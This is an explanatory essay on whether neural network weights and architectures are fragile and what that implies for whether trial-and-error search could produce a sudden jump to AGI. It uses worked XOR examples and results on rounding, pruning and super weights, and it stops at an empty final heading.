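# Fragility of neural network solutions and whether search can find AI systems that work

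## Models, architectures and search: the background

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure starts with random values, measures how badly the network performs, and makes many small changes that improve it. Researchers choose a network's architecture, or overall plan, in a similar way, by trying variants and keeping the ones that score well. This kind of trial and error needs nearly right candidates to perform better than ones that are far off, because otherwise the results don't show which direction to search in. Passwords lack this property, since a guess with one wrong character is as useless as a guess with ten. If a working design for advanced AI were like a password, so that even a slight change stopped it from working, it would be unclear how trial and error could find it.

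Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, raised this question in the comments under his Alignment Newsletter 80 (January 2020). That issue summarised four conversations with researchers, including Shah, who were optimistic that the field would solve AI safety "by default". Shah was optimistic partly because he expected gradual progress, which would let people see problems in weaker systems while there was still time to fix them. He gave around a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe, even without extra work by people focused on the long-term future. For a world in which capabilities jump suddenly, he gave a 70% chance of doom, with far more uncertainty because he found that world hard to picture. Much of his optimism therefore depended on whether such a jump could happen, and fragility was his reason for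 doubting that trial and error could produce one.

### Weights, architecture and training

The simplest networks are feedforward networks, which the textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes as a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))). Each function is a layer, and a unit computes each number in a layer's output. The last layer gives the answer, and the layers before it are called hidden layers. A unit typically multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. One common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

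A very small network is enough to show all the parts. The task is "exclusive or", or XOR: given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, return 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and otherwise return 0. Cinar and Gaussier (2017), in their lecture slides, reproduce a solution from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. It has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and one output, y:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
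h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

If both inputs are 0, then h₁, h₂ and the output are all 0. If only one input is 1, then h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is 1. If both are 1, then h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

This network has nine adjustable numbers, called weights. Four multiply the inputs to the hidden units, two multiply the hidden units' outputs, and three are biases, two of which are zero. The architecture is everything else: two inputs, two hidden units with ReLU, one output, and a connection from every unit to every unit in the next layer. The same architecture can compute a different function with different weights. Large language models also consist of an architecture and weights, but they have billions of weights.

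Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For XOR, this can be the sum of the squared differences between the network's output and the right answer in each of the four cases. The solution above has a loss of zero. Suppose the last weight is −1.5 instead of −2 and the other eight are unchanged. With both inputs at 1, the network returns 0.5 instead of 0, and the loss is 0.25. The slope of the loss with respect to that weight is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, so raising the weight slightly increases the loss and lowering it slightly reduces the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope, by the slope times a small number called the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight goes to −1.6 and the loss falls to 0.16. The next step takes the weight to −1.68 and the loss to about 0.10.

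In practice, gradient descent moves all the weights at once, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes. *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019) describes backpropagation on a network of this shape as a search that starts at a random point on an error surface and follows the slopes. The search takes a while even for XOR. *A Threshold-based Scheme for Reinforcement Learning in Neural Networks* (2016) reports one set-up in which a network with three hidden units needed 2,182 presentations of training patterns, though the figure would change with other starting weights or another learning rate.

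### Random and evolutionary search over weights

Gradient descent is a form of local search, which improves a candidate by small steps. Random search draws each candidate independently of the ones before it. For the XOR network, it would repeatedly draw nine numbers at random, compute the loss on the four cases, and keep the best set so far. Its success depends on the share of draws that work. If one in a thousand works, the search takes a thousand draws on average, but if only one in a trillion does, the method is impractical. Gan and Isola (2026) recall in *Neural Thickets* that Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio found in 2001 that random guessing solved some benchmark problems, and took this as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy. For a network with a billion weights, the chance of randomly guessing weights that produce a ChatGPT is astronomically small.

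Guessing weights is more plausible after pretraining, the long first stage of training on general data. Gan and Isola made small random changes to the weights of pretrained language models, scored each altered copy on a task, kept the best 50 and had them vote on the answers. On models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat the standard methods of further training at an equal training budget, although some of those methods were tested without voting. They concluded that better weights for a given task are common near those of a large pretrained model. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, then matched or exceeded them on most reasoning tasks by adding a random bias to the model's output scores instead of changing its weights. Varied answers, selection and voting may therefore explain much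 of the improvement, which makes Gan and Isola's experiment weaker evidence about where good weights are. Neither team suggests that guessing would work on an untrained network.

Evolutionary search falls between guessing and gradient descent because it makes random changes to candidates that have already done well. On the XOR network, one could make fifty copies of the current nine weights, add a small random number to every weight in every copy, score the copies, and build the next round from those that score best. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the aim of evolution strategies, a family of such methods, as maximising the average of R(θ + σε), where θ is the current list of weights, R is the score, ε is a list of random numbers from a bell curve, and σ sets the size of the changes. The average covers a neighbourhood of θ, so a single excellent point surrounded by bad ones adds little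 to it.

Evolution strategies use only scores and don't compute gradients. For years they were limited to models with millions of weights, until Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to every weight of language models with billions. Gradients remain the usual way to train such models. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that evolutionary pretraining, as opposed to adjusting a finished model, needs large populations.

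### Searching over architectures

Because evolution needs no slopes, it can also change quantities that must be whole numbers, such as the number of hidden units. Stanley and Miikkulainen showed this on XOR in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002), which introduced a method called NEAT. They started with 150 networks that had no hidden units. No such network can compute XOR, because no straight line separates the input pairs that should give 1 from those that should give 0. Mutations then altered weights, added connections, or split a connection by putting a new unit in the middle. Each network's score rose as its total error over the four input pairs fell.

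Adding a unit usually makes a network worse at first, and in open competition the new unit would disappear before its weights had time to adjust. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species, and networks compete mainly within their own species. The method succeeded in all 100 runs, taking an average of 32 generations, or 4,755 networks. The worst run took 13,459 networks. The solutions had an average of 2.35 hidden units, compared with one in the smallest possible network.

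NEAT changes weights and structure together. Neural architecture search (NAS) more often separates them into two nested searches, as *Neural Architecture Search for Dense Prediction Tasks in Computer Vision* (2022) describes. The inner search trains the weights of one architecture on training data. The outer search looks for the architecture that, once trained, performs best on separate validation data. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) divides any NAS method into a search space (which architectures it can represent), a search strategy (how it picks the next architecture to try) and a way of estimating each architecture's performance.

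For XOR, the search space might allow zero to three hidden units in a single layer, with ReLU, the sigmoid (a smooth S-shaped function) or no activation function. That makes ten architectures, since the choice of activation function makes no difference without hidden units. The outer search trains each one by gradient descent and records its final loss, with no separate validation data because XOR has only four possible inputs. Six of the ten cannot compute XOR however long they train. One has no hidden units, three have no activation function and so can only compute straight-line relationships, and two have an activation function but just one hidden unit, which is too few when the inputs have no direct connection to the output. The other four can compute XOR, but a training run from an unlucky start may miss the solution and make a good architecture look bad.

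Realistic search spaces contain far too many architectures to try them all, so the outer search may draw architectures at random, evolve them, or blend the options into a continuous scale so that gradient descent applies. Each trial can require a full training run. According to *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020), one early search on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, used 22,400 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), while another method needed 27.

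### Three levels of search

Somebody had to choose the ten architectures, and that choice belongs to a third level of search, above weights and architectures. The candidates at this level are research ideas, such as a new kind of layer, a new training objective or a new search space for NAS. Researchers take a method that works, alter it, run experiments and publish what helped. In the 2020 comments, Shah treated trial-and-error machine learning research as a local search through ideas. Nobody has a list of these ideas or an agreed measure of the distance between two of them, so the comparison to local search is looser than it is for weights.

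The result of an experiment comparing ideas can also depend on its size. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, beat older convolutional networks at recognising images only once the pretraining data had grown well beyond ImageNet's one million images. A researcher who compared the two on less data would have chosen convolutional networks, even though transformers do better with more.

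The levels also differ in what counts as damage. Replacing all nine weights of the XOR network with random numbers destroys the solution but leaves the architecture intact, so gradient descent can train it again. Removing one of the two hidden units leaves an architecture that cannot compute XOR, however it is trained.

### AGI, FOOM and the case for gradual progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. FOOM is an informal name for a sudden jump from AI far below that level to AGI or beyond, with no system slightly less capable than AGI in between. Many writers instead use the word for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* traces that idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine could be used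 to design an even better one. Good also guessed that no such machine would be really useful until it was close to the critical size, which would make the transition very short.

An explosion of that kind could take very little calendar time and still pass through every intermediate stage. The DeepMind paper's assumption of "approximate continuity" is that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. It does not specify how quickly those inputs might grow. Fragility is relevant to whether a stage can be skipped, but much less relevant to how long each stage lasts.

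Shah made the same distinction in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He expected AI twice as capable as a human, then three times, then four, possibly in quick succession. A jump from below human level to far above it within a week would have alarmed him. He thought that if progress was gradual, AI systems would fail in survivable ways before they could fail in fatal ones, and that developers would learn from those failures instead of patching over them. He ranked this first among his reasons for optimism.

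Shah explained more fully why he expected the gradual path in the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, a podcast episode from April 2020. He argued that much of the progress in AI came from increases in computing power, which are fairly predictable. Many people were trying hard to build AGI, so they would already have found the easy improvements, and it would be surprising if all of them had missed one decisive thing. A jump would need a new approach that appeared from nowhere, overtook deep learning and then reached human level very quickly. Shah himself raised the objection that few people were looking for such an approach, because nearly all the extra effort was going into deep learning. He also expected AI systems that were somewhat good at improving themselves to arrive before systems that were very good at it.

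He put the chance of a gradual path at 95% if AGI came within a couple of decades, and about 80% if it took three to five. For AGI centuries away he first said 65 to 70%, because there would be more time for a paradigm shift, but then said 80% might be right there too. These figures came from his own model alone, and he predicted that five hours of conversation with someone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has a much darker view of AI risk, would move him towards expecting a sudden jump. Buck Shlegeris, the other guest, put the chance of a gradual path at about 70%. He agreed that machine learning had mostly advanced through ideas that were obvious or decades old. But he thought relativity could have been discovered fifty years earlier, and that a new idea could plausibly bring AI to human level quite fast.

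## What makes a solution fragile

In the 2020 comments, Shah called something fragile if it "breaks and doesn't work" after "even a slight change". A password fits this description, but a neural network is harder to judge because its weights can change by any amount and in any combination, and its performance usually declines gradually.

### A definition for weights and architectures

A claim of fragility has to fix a search space (weights, say, or architectures), the size of the changes and the distribution they come from, a score for performance, and a threshold for how large a drop in the score counts as breaking. In the notation of evolution strategies, with weights θ, score R and a random change σε, the fragility of θ is

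F(θ) = P[ R(θ) − R(θ + σε) > m ]

which is the probability that a random change of size σ lowers the score by more than m. If F is close to 1, nearly every change breaks the solution, and it is fragile at that σ and m. If F is close to 0, it is non-fragile. Many solutions will fall somewhere in between.

The choice of threshold alone can determine whether a solution counts as fragile. Suppose that only the last weight of the XOR network, −2, receives a random change, with σ = 0.1. This affects only the case where both inputs are 1, making the output equal to the change instead of 0. If any output above 0.5 counts as a 1, the network fails only when the change exceeds 0.5, which happens about three times in ten million. If the loss has to stay below 0.0001, the network fails when the change exceeds 0.01 in either direction, and F is 92%.

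Small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in the network as a whole. If every weight in a billion-weight network changes by about 0.01, the new network is a distance of about 316 from the old one, because distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The score might measure performance on the training data or on new data, and a network can do well on the first but badly on the second. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks. They proved that in some settings flat solutions, whose training loss barely rises when the weights move, do well on new data, but found that in other settings some of the flattest solutions do badly. A low F means that a network's neighbours score about as well as it does, so a poor network can also have a low F.

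Changes to an architecture come as whole edits, so we measure their size by the number of edits instead of σ. Two of the ten candidate architectures for XOR are neighbours if they differ by one hidden unit or by the activation function. The architecture with two ReLU units has four neighbours. Two of them can compute XOR (three ReLU units and two sigmoid units), and two cannot (one ReLU unit and two units with no activation function). If all four edits are equally likely, F is one half. For three ReLU units, F is one third, since the only neighbour that fails is the one without an activation function. These figures assume that each edited network is retrained from scratch. If the network kept its old weights, replacing ReLU with the sigmoid would make it return about −0.27 in cases where it should return 1.

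### Average case and worst case

Shah's phrase could mean that most slight changes break a solution, or only that some slight change does. The formula for F measures the average case. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses a measure of the worst case called sharpness, adapted from Keskar and colleagues. Sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the solution, divided by one plus the loss at the solution.

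In a large network, the worst case can be far worse than the average case. A small step away from a minimum of the loss raises it by about half the curvature in the direction of the step, times the square of the step's length. The worst case therefore depends only on the most sharply curved direction, while the average case depends on the mean curvature over all directions. Suppose a network has a million weights and its loss curves in only one direction, with a curvature of 1,000. A step of length 1 in that direction raises the loss by 500. A step of length 1 in a random direction raises it by 0.0005 on average, because almost none of the step lies along the curved direction. With m set at 0.01, fewer than one in 100,000 of these random steps would break the network, but an adversary who knew the curved direction could break it with a much smaller step.

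A password is fragile in both the average case and the worst case, which may be why the difference is easy to miss. The average case matters more for trial and error, because random mutations are unlikely to hit a rare disastrous direction. Gradient descent isn't random, but it moves in a direction that lowers the loss, at least if the step is small enough. Worst-case fragility matters much more when someone is looking for a weakness.

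### The measure of distance

Both readings depend on how we measure the size of a change. Dinh and colleagues showed that this is a problem for the popular idea that flat solutions do better on new data, because one can make a solution flatter or sharper at will without changing what the network does.

The smallest example has one hidden unit and no biases, with output v · relu(u · x), where relu is the ReLU function. With u = v = 1, the network returns x for any positive x. With u = 100 and v = 0.01 it returns exactly the same, because multiplying the input to a ReLU by 100 multiplies its result by 100, and v then divides by 100. Small additions to the weights, however, have very different effects:

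| Weights | Output at x = 1 | After adding 0.1 to v | After adding 0.1 to u |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1, v = 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| u = 100, v = 0.01 | 1 | 11 | 1.001 |

Adding 0.1 to v changes the output by 10% at u = 1 and makes it eleven times as large at u = 100. The formula for F shows a similar difference when both weights receive random changes with σ = 0.1 and the network counts as broken if its output moves by more than half. The network breaks in fewer than one in a thousand draws at u = v = 1, and in 96% of draws at u = 100 and v = 0.01.

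Dinh and colleagues proved that the same rescaling can make the steepest direction at almost any minimum of a ReLU network arbitrarily steep. In deeper networks, it can do this to many directions at once, so averaging over directions doesn't solve the problem. Another common measure is the volume of the connected region around a solution where the loss stays nearly the same. This region extends endlessly along the line of equivalent rescaled networks, so its volume is infinite for every minimum and can't be used to compare them.

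Making each change proportional to the weight it applies to stops rescaling from affecting F, because a 10% increase in v then has the same effect at u = 1 as at u = 100. But a weight of zero never changes under this rule. Two of the three biases in the XOR network are zero, so the test would not measure how sensitive the network is to them.

Rescaling is only one way to redescribe a network. Any one-to-one relabelling of the weights leaves the network's function unchanged and can turn a sharp minimum into a flat one, or the reverse. Some relabellings are common in practice. Weight normalisation, for instance, stores a group of weights as a direction and a separate length. Dinh and colleagues concluded that flatness has no bearing on how a network behaves on new data until one specifies how the weights are written down.

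One could instead measure distance by behaviour, so that two networks are close if their outputs are close. Dinh and colleagues mention measures of this kind, which size a change in the weights by how much it alters the function. They make sense for deciding how far a training step should go, but they would make the idea of fragility nearly meaningless, because if a slight change is by definition one that barely alters the outputs, hardly any slight change can break anything.

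When the question is about search, the search's own steps set the distance over which to measure fragility. Suppose the target at x = 1 is 1, and v is 10% too high, so that the output is 1.1. At u = 1, the slope of the squared error with respect to v is 2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves v from 1.1 to 1.08, which brings the output closer to the target. At u = 100, v starts at 0.011 and the slope is 2 × 0.1 × 100 = 20, so the same learning rate moves v to −1.989 and the output from 1.1 to about −199. The two networks compute the same function, but plain gradient descent at this learning rate can settle near only one of them. The arbitrariness that Dinh and colleagues exposed is a problem for anyone who treats fragility as a property of the function, but much less of a problem for someone asking how a particular search, with particular steps, will behave near a particular solution.

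### Networks, programs and algorithms

The choice of distance also affects comparisons between neural networks and ordinary software. *The paradox of robustness*, a forum post, contrasted learned networks with hand-coded agents, which it held would almost certainly break if a single line were changed. In the comments, its author gave A* search, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route between two points, as an example. People describe a neural network by its weights, which tolerate slight changes, and A* by its lines of code, which generally don't.

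One commenter replied that this was a fact about the programming language, not the algorithm. In principle, A* would be robust if someone wrote it by hand into the weights of a neural network, and a learned network would no longer be robust if someone wrote it out in Python with one line for every arithmetic operation. The commenter wanted a measure of distance between algorithms that didn't depend on the language they were written in.

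The reply makes a good case against treating changes to weights and changes to code as the same kind of thing, but it is less secure as a prediction about particular programs. Whether A* in weights would be robust depends on how someone builds it. A long chain of steps that each magnify small errors would fail quickly, while a design that rounds its intermediate results to 0 or 1 could tolerate a good deal of noise. In Python, the kind of edit matters as much as the language. One line of the XOR network would read h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 - 1). Deleting a bracket stops the program, but replacing the last 1 with 1.01 only moves the output from 0 to 0.02 when both inputs are 1. Writing a learned network in Python therefore makes it fragile to random changes of characters, but doesn't change how fragile it is to small changes in its numbers.

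A distance that depended only on the algorithm would have to be zero between two programs that implement the same algorithm, so defining it would require deciding when two programs do. Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, describes a range of possible answers. The strictest treats every program as a different algorithm. The loosest treats all programs that compute the same function as one algorithm, which would make every correct method of sorting a list identical. Algorithms in the usual sense lie between these extremes, and Yanofsky accepts that people will draw the line in different places.

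Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise line separates one algorithm from another. Their first example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Euclid used repeated subtraction, while modern textbooks usually use division. Most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm", although the subtraction version is slower and takes different steps. The difference can even disappear, depending on how numbers are written. If a Turing machine (a very simple theoretical computer) writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions become the same program.

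Another example in the same paper is quicksort, which sorts a list by choosing one element, the pivot, and separating the smaller elements from the larger ones. Some versions take the median of three elements as the pivot. Using five elements instead of three, or seven instead of five, hardly seems to make a new algorithm. But if the number grows until the pivot is the median of the entire list, finding it is practically as hard as sorting the list. Blass and colleagues add that whether two programs count as the same algorithm depends on a person's purpose. Two programs that differ only in how much memory they need may count as the same on a large computer and as different on a phone.

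*A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) constructs a distance that is nearly independent of the programming language. A chain of transformations turns one program into another, and each transformation must preserve what every possible program computes. The size of a transformation is the length of the shortest program that carries it out. The distance between two programs is the size of the largest transformation in a chain, minimized over all chains that connect them. Because only the largest transformation counts, small differences do not add up, although a distance can allow this where a yes-or-no relation cannot. The two ends of the quicksort series can therefore be no further apart than the most distant pair of neighbours along it.

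This distance does not do what the commenter wanted. It compares only programs that compute the same function, while a test of fragility has to compare a working program with a broken one. Switching to another language can also change every distance by up to a constant, which may be larger than the small distances that matter for fragility. Doubrovinski proved that, for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no procedure can compute the distance even approximately.

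Another approach is to learn a distance from examples. A comment on the forum post *Distance functions are hard* points out that face recognition systems already do this successfully, and that distances written by hand tend to fail. But there is a fact about whether two photographs show the same person, and Blass and colleagues deny that there is a settled fact about whether two algorithms are the same. So a statement about a solution's fragility has to specify how the solution is represented, for example as weights on a particular scale or as code under particular kinds of edits.

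### Other things people call fragility

Much of the literature on neural networks uses "fragility" to mean sensitivity to altered inputs. *Fragility in AIs Using Artificial Neural Networks*, in Communications of the ACM, calls a network fragile if minor changes in its data cause major shifts in how it classifies them. The classic example is a network that recognises stop signs until someone alters a small percentage of the pixels. That kind of fragility concerns changes to the input with the weights fixed, whereas F is measured by changing the weights and keeping the test inputs fixed. The one-unit network shows that F can change while sensitivity to inputs stays the same. Adding 0.1 to a positive x adds 0.1 to the output at both u = 1 and u = 100, because the function is the same, but F rises from almost nothing at u = 1 to 96% at u = 100.

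Research on altered inputs usually concerns the worst case. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how an attacker can use gradient-based search, the same kind of method that trained the network, to find images on which it fails. Measuring distance is a problem here too. Dinh and colleagues cite work showing that shifting a picture by one to four pixels, which a person would barely notice, can count as a large change in a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

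A training run is unstable if a small change to its settings, such as the learning rate or the random starting weights, makes it fail. Instability is a property of the training process, and the solution it is meant to reach may still be robust. For example, in the XOR network with a last weight of −1.5, gradient descent on that weight moves it steadily toward −2 at a learning rate of 0.1. At a learning rate of 1.1, the weight jumps to −2.6, then back to −1.28, and each further jump is larger than the one before. The solution at −2 tolerates the same changes at both learning rates.

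In AI safety, "fragility" often refers to the claim, associated with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that nearly everything people care about could be lost if a powerful AI pursued a slightly wrong description of human values. Here the description of the goal changes, and the score is how good the resulting world would be. This claim also needs a measure of distance, because two descriptions that seem close to a person may be far apart in the concepts an AI system uses. This kind of fragility is independent of fragility in the weights, because a network could keep all its abilities under large random changes to its weights and still pursue a slightly wrong goal with disastrous results.

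## How much change trained weights can bear

Developers routinely round the weights of finished language models to save memory, delete some to save computation, or train them further on new data. None of this would be practical if nearly every small change broke a model, so weights are not fragile in the way a password is, where changing any one character makes it fail. But how much change a model can withstand depends heavily on the kind of change, and in some models removing a single weight is enough to ruin the whole model.

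### Random noise and rounding

The most direct way to estimate F, the probability that a random change breaks a network, is to add a random number to every weight. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) reports such a test on language models that write code. The DeepSeek models kept their performance until the noise level reached 0.005, then got sharply worse. At high noise, quantized versions of the models, which store each weight in fewer bits, mostly held up better than the originals.

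Quantization changes a model's weights by rounding them to values that fit in fewer bits. Models usually train with 16 or 32 bits per weight, whereas four bits allow only 16 different values and three bits only eight. To limit the rounding error, most methods give each small group of weights, typically 128, its own scale. If the weights in a group run from −0.1 to 0.1, the 16 values are about 0.013 apart, and rounding moves a weight by up to 0.007. With three bits, it moves a weight by up to 0.014.

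Low-bit versions of modern networks are widely used, and in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) call these networks surprisingly easy to quantize. They applied 3-bit and 4-bit rounding to models of up to 32 billion weights. Their main method, GPTQ, picks rounded weights that keep each layer's outputs on sample text close to the originals, rather than simply rounding each weight to the nearest value. Its success shows that a harmless rounding exists near most trained models, but not that a random change of the same size would be harmless.

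### Deleting weights

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, and many can be removed this way before accuracy drops sharply. *ROSE* (2026) reports tests of Llama-3-8B pruned with a standard method called SparseGPT. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 69.4% with 30% of the weights removed, 68.5% with 40% removed, and 37.3% with 80% removed. At 80%, the model scored 49% on a test with two options per question, which is about what random guessing would score.

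Light pruning sometimes doesn't hurt a model's performance. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) covers two models that reason at length before they answer, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. Deleting 10% or 20% of their individual weights mostly maintained or raised their scores, although one simple pruning method did worse at 20% on s1.1-7B. Removing whole layers lowered scores substantially.

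Removing parts of a model does less harm to larger models. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) compares Qwen3 models of different sizes after whole components were removed, and the 4-billion-weight model lost far more performance than the 32-billion-weight one. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, pruned Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides most of its weights into blocks called experts, here 128 per layer, and a router sends each piece of text to only a few of them. The team removed experts either at random or by rules designed to keep a varied set.

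| Model and method | Score before | After a smaller deletion | After a larger deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, selected components | 72.1 | 71.1 (20%) | 66.5 (50%) |
| Qwen3-4B, selected components | 65.4 | 63.0 (20%) | 47.6 (50%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, selected experts, maths | 79.9 | 78.6 (25%) | 60.9 (50%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, random experts, maths | 79.9 | 48.9 (25%) | 10.9 (50%) |

The last row is the closest to F because the other rows used methods that search for parts the model can work without. It also has by far the worst result, though deleting a random quarter of all experts is not a slight change. On general tasks, the same deletion did less harm, lowering the average score from 77.3 to 68.6.

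### Super weights and super experts

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that deleting a single weight can destroy a model's ability to write text. Llama-7B has one such "super weight". According to Apple's summary of the work, deleting thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, does only slight harm. A super weight is usually in an early layer, where it produces one extremely large number that later layers pass along. This number holds down the probability of very common words such as "the". Without it, those words become much more likely and meaningful words less likely. *Cherry on Top* (Cui and Wang, 2024) found a similar but less extreme pattern across many models, in which a small share of the weights has a large influence and the vast majority have very little.

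Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on ten models. In five of them, they zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. Zeroing one weight in Mistral-7B lowered its score on a four-option multiple-choice science test from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give. Zeroing three in Meta-Llama-3-8B lowered its score from 80.8% to 25.1%. OLMo-7B's score fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from under 10 to over 42,000.

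In the other five models, zeroing two weights had no measurable effect. But the team picked the largest weights in these models instead of looking for the extreme numbers that super weights produce, so these models may still have super weights. One of the five, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, belongs to the same family as a model that collapsed.

Mixture-of-experts models have a counterpart on a larger scale, a handful of experts in each model that produce extreme values. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, identified these experts, removed them, and compared the damage with that from removing random experts. The scores are averages over several tests, and DeepSeek-R1 was given harder reasoning tests than the other models.

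| Model | Super experts | Score before | Without super experts | Without random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |

Removing ten experts from DeepSeek-R1 does far more damage in the worst case than on average. The worst choice of ten takes the score almost to zero, but a random ten will include at least one of the model's super experts only about 0.6% of the time. If the other experts are as dispensable as the random test suggests, F for this kind of change is below 1%.

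Heavy random pruning may do damage partly because removing more experts makes it more likely that a super expert, the worst kind to lose, is among them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three super experts, each in a different layer. Removing a random quarter of the experts in each layer removes at least one super expert 58% of the time, and removing half does so 88% of the time.

The distance a change moves a network's weights is not enough to predict the damage it does. The largest weight in OLMo-1B is about 0.83, so zeroing its two super weights moves the network at most 1.2, yet this lowers its science test score from 60.6% to 27.0%. Noise of 0.001 on each of its 1.28 billion weights would move it about 36, though that noise level is well below the one at which the DeepSeek code models failed. Such noise would change a weight of 0.83 by only about a thousandth of its value, which may be why models can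 tolerate it while depending so heavily on a few weights.

Changes smaller than deletion can also harm a model when they are concentrated in the wrong weights. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 weights they ranked highest as super weights in OLMo-1B, accuracy fell to 25.3%. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of layer raised it to 64.2%, although they ran that comparison only once.

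Not every model has a single point of failure. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for super weights in four mixture-of-experts models and found them only in Qwen3, inside the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. He suggests that most such models spread work more evenly across their experts during training, but he did not test this.

### Longer pretraining and sensitivity

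A model's average tolerance for changes to its weights might shrink as it trains. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens (pieces of text), then added random noise of a fixed size to their weights. The longer the pretraining, the more the noise raised perplexity. Past a certain point, this sensitivity outweighed the benefit of more training, so models pretrained for longer were worse after the noise than models pretrained for less time.

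A similar pattern appeared after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than an earlier version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions. This did not happen in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The larger model may not have trained long enough to show the effect, since 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per weight, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model.

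Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues disputed the role of training length. Most training runs reduce the learning rate towards the end, and they found that this reduction coincides with the loss of tolerance to rounding. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the error from 4-bit rounding rose early in training, stayed fairly level through trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate, and jumped when the rate fell. In their own experiments, models with 160 million weights ended with similar rounding errors after anywhere from 10 to 100 billion tokens, if the learning rate stayed constant until a final drop. When the rate declined gradually over the whole run, as in the controlled experiments of Springer and colleagues, longer runs did produce models more sensitive to rounding.

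This may be because plain gradient descent can settle only where the curvature of the loss is below 2 divided by the learning rate. In the XOR network, the curvature along the last weight is 2, but the limit at a learning rate of 1.1 is about 1.8, so each jump was larger than the one before. A lower learning rate raises the limit and lets training enter sharper regions. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute the effect that Springer and colleagues found to this process, although they note that nobody has definitively shown that language models follow the same rule.

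If sharpness is the cause, training that avoids sharp regions should help. Watts, Li and colleagues tested this in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At every step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the slope there, and uses that slope to update the original weights. In models with 60 million weights, later training on code raised the loss on the original data by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM and by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining. The team also applied SAM to OLMo-2-1B for 50 billion tokens at the end of a pretraining run of 4 trillion. Compared with a model that finished pretraining in the usual way, this one lost 31% less of its earlier ability after training on maths and 40% less after its weights were rounded to 4 bits.

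Longer pretraining can therefore make a model more sensitive, but this isn't inevitable. In the small models, SAM's advantage remained when Watts and colleagues compared networks with the same pretraining loss, so networks that perform equally well can differ considerably in how much change they tolerate.

### Flat minima and generalization

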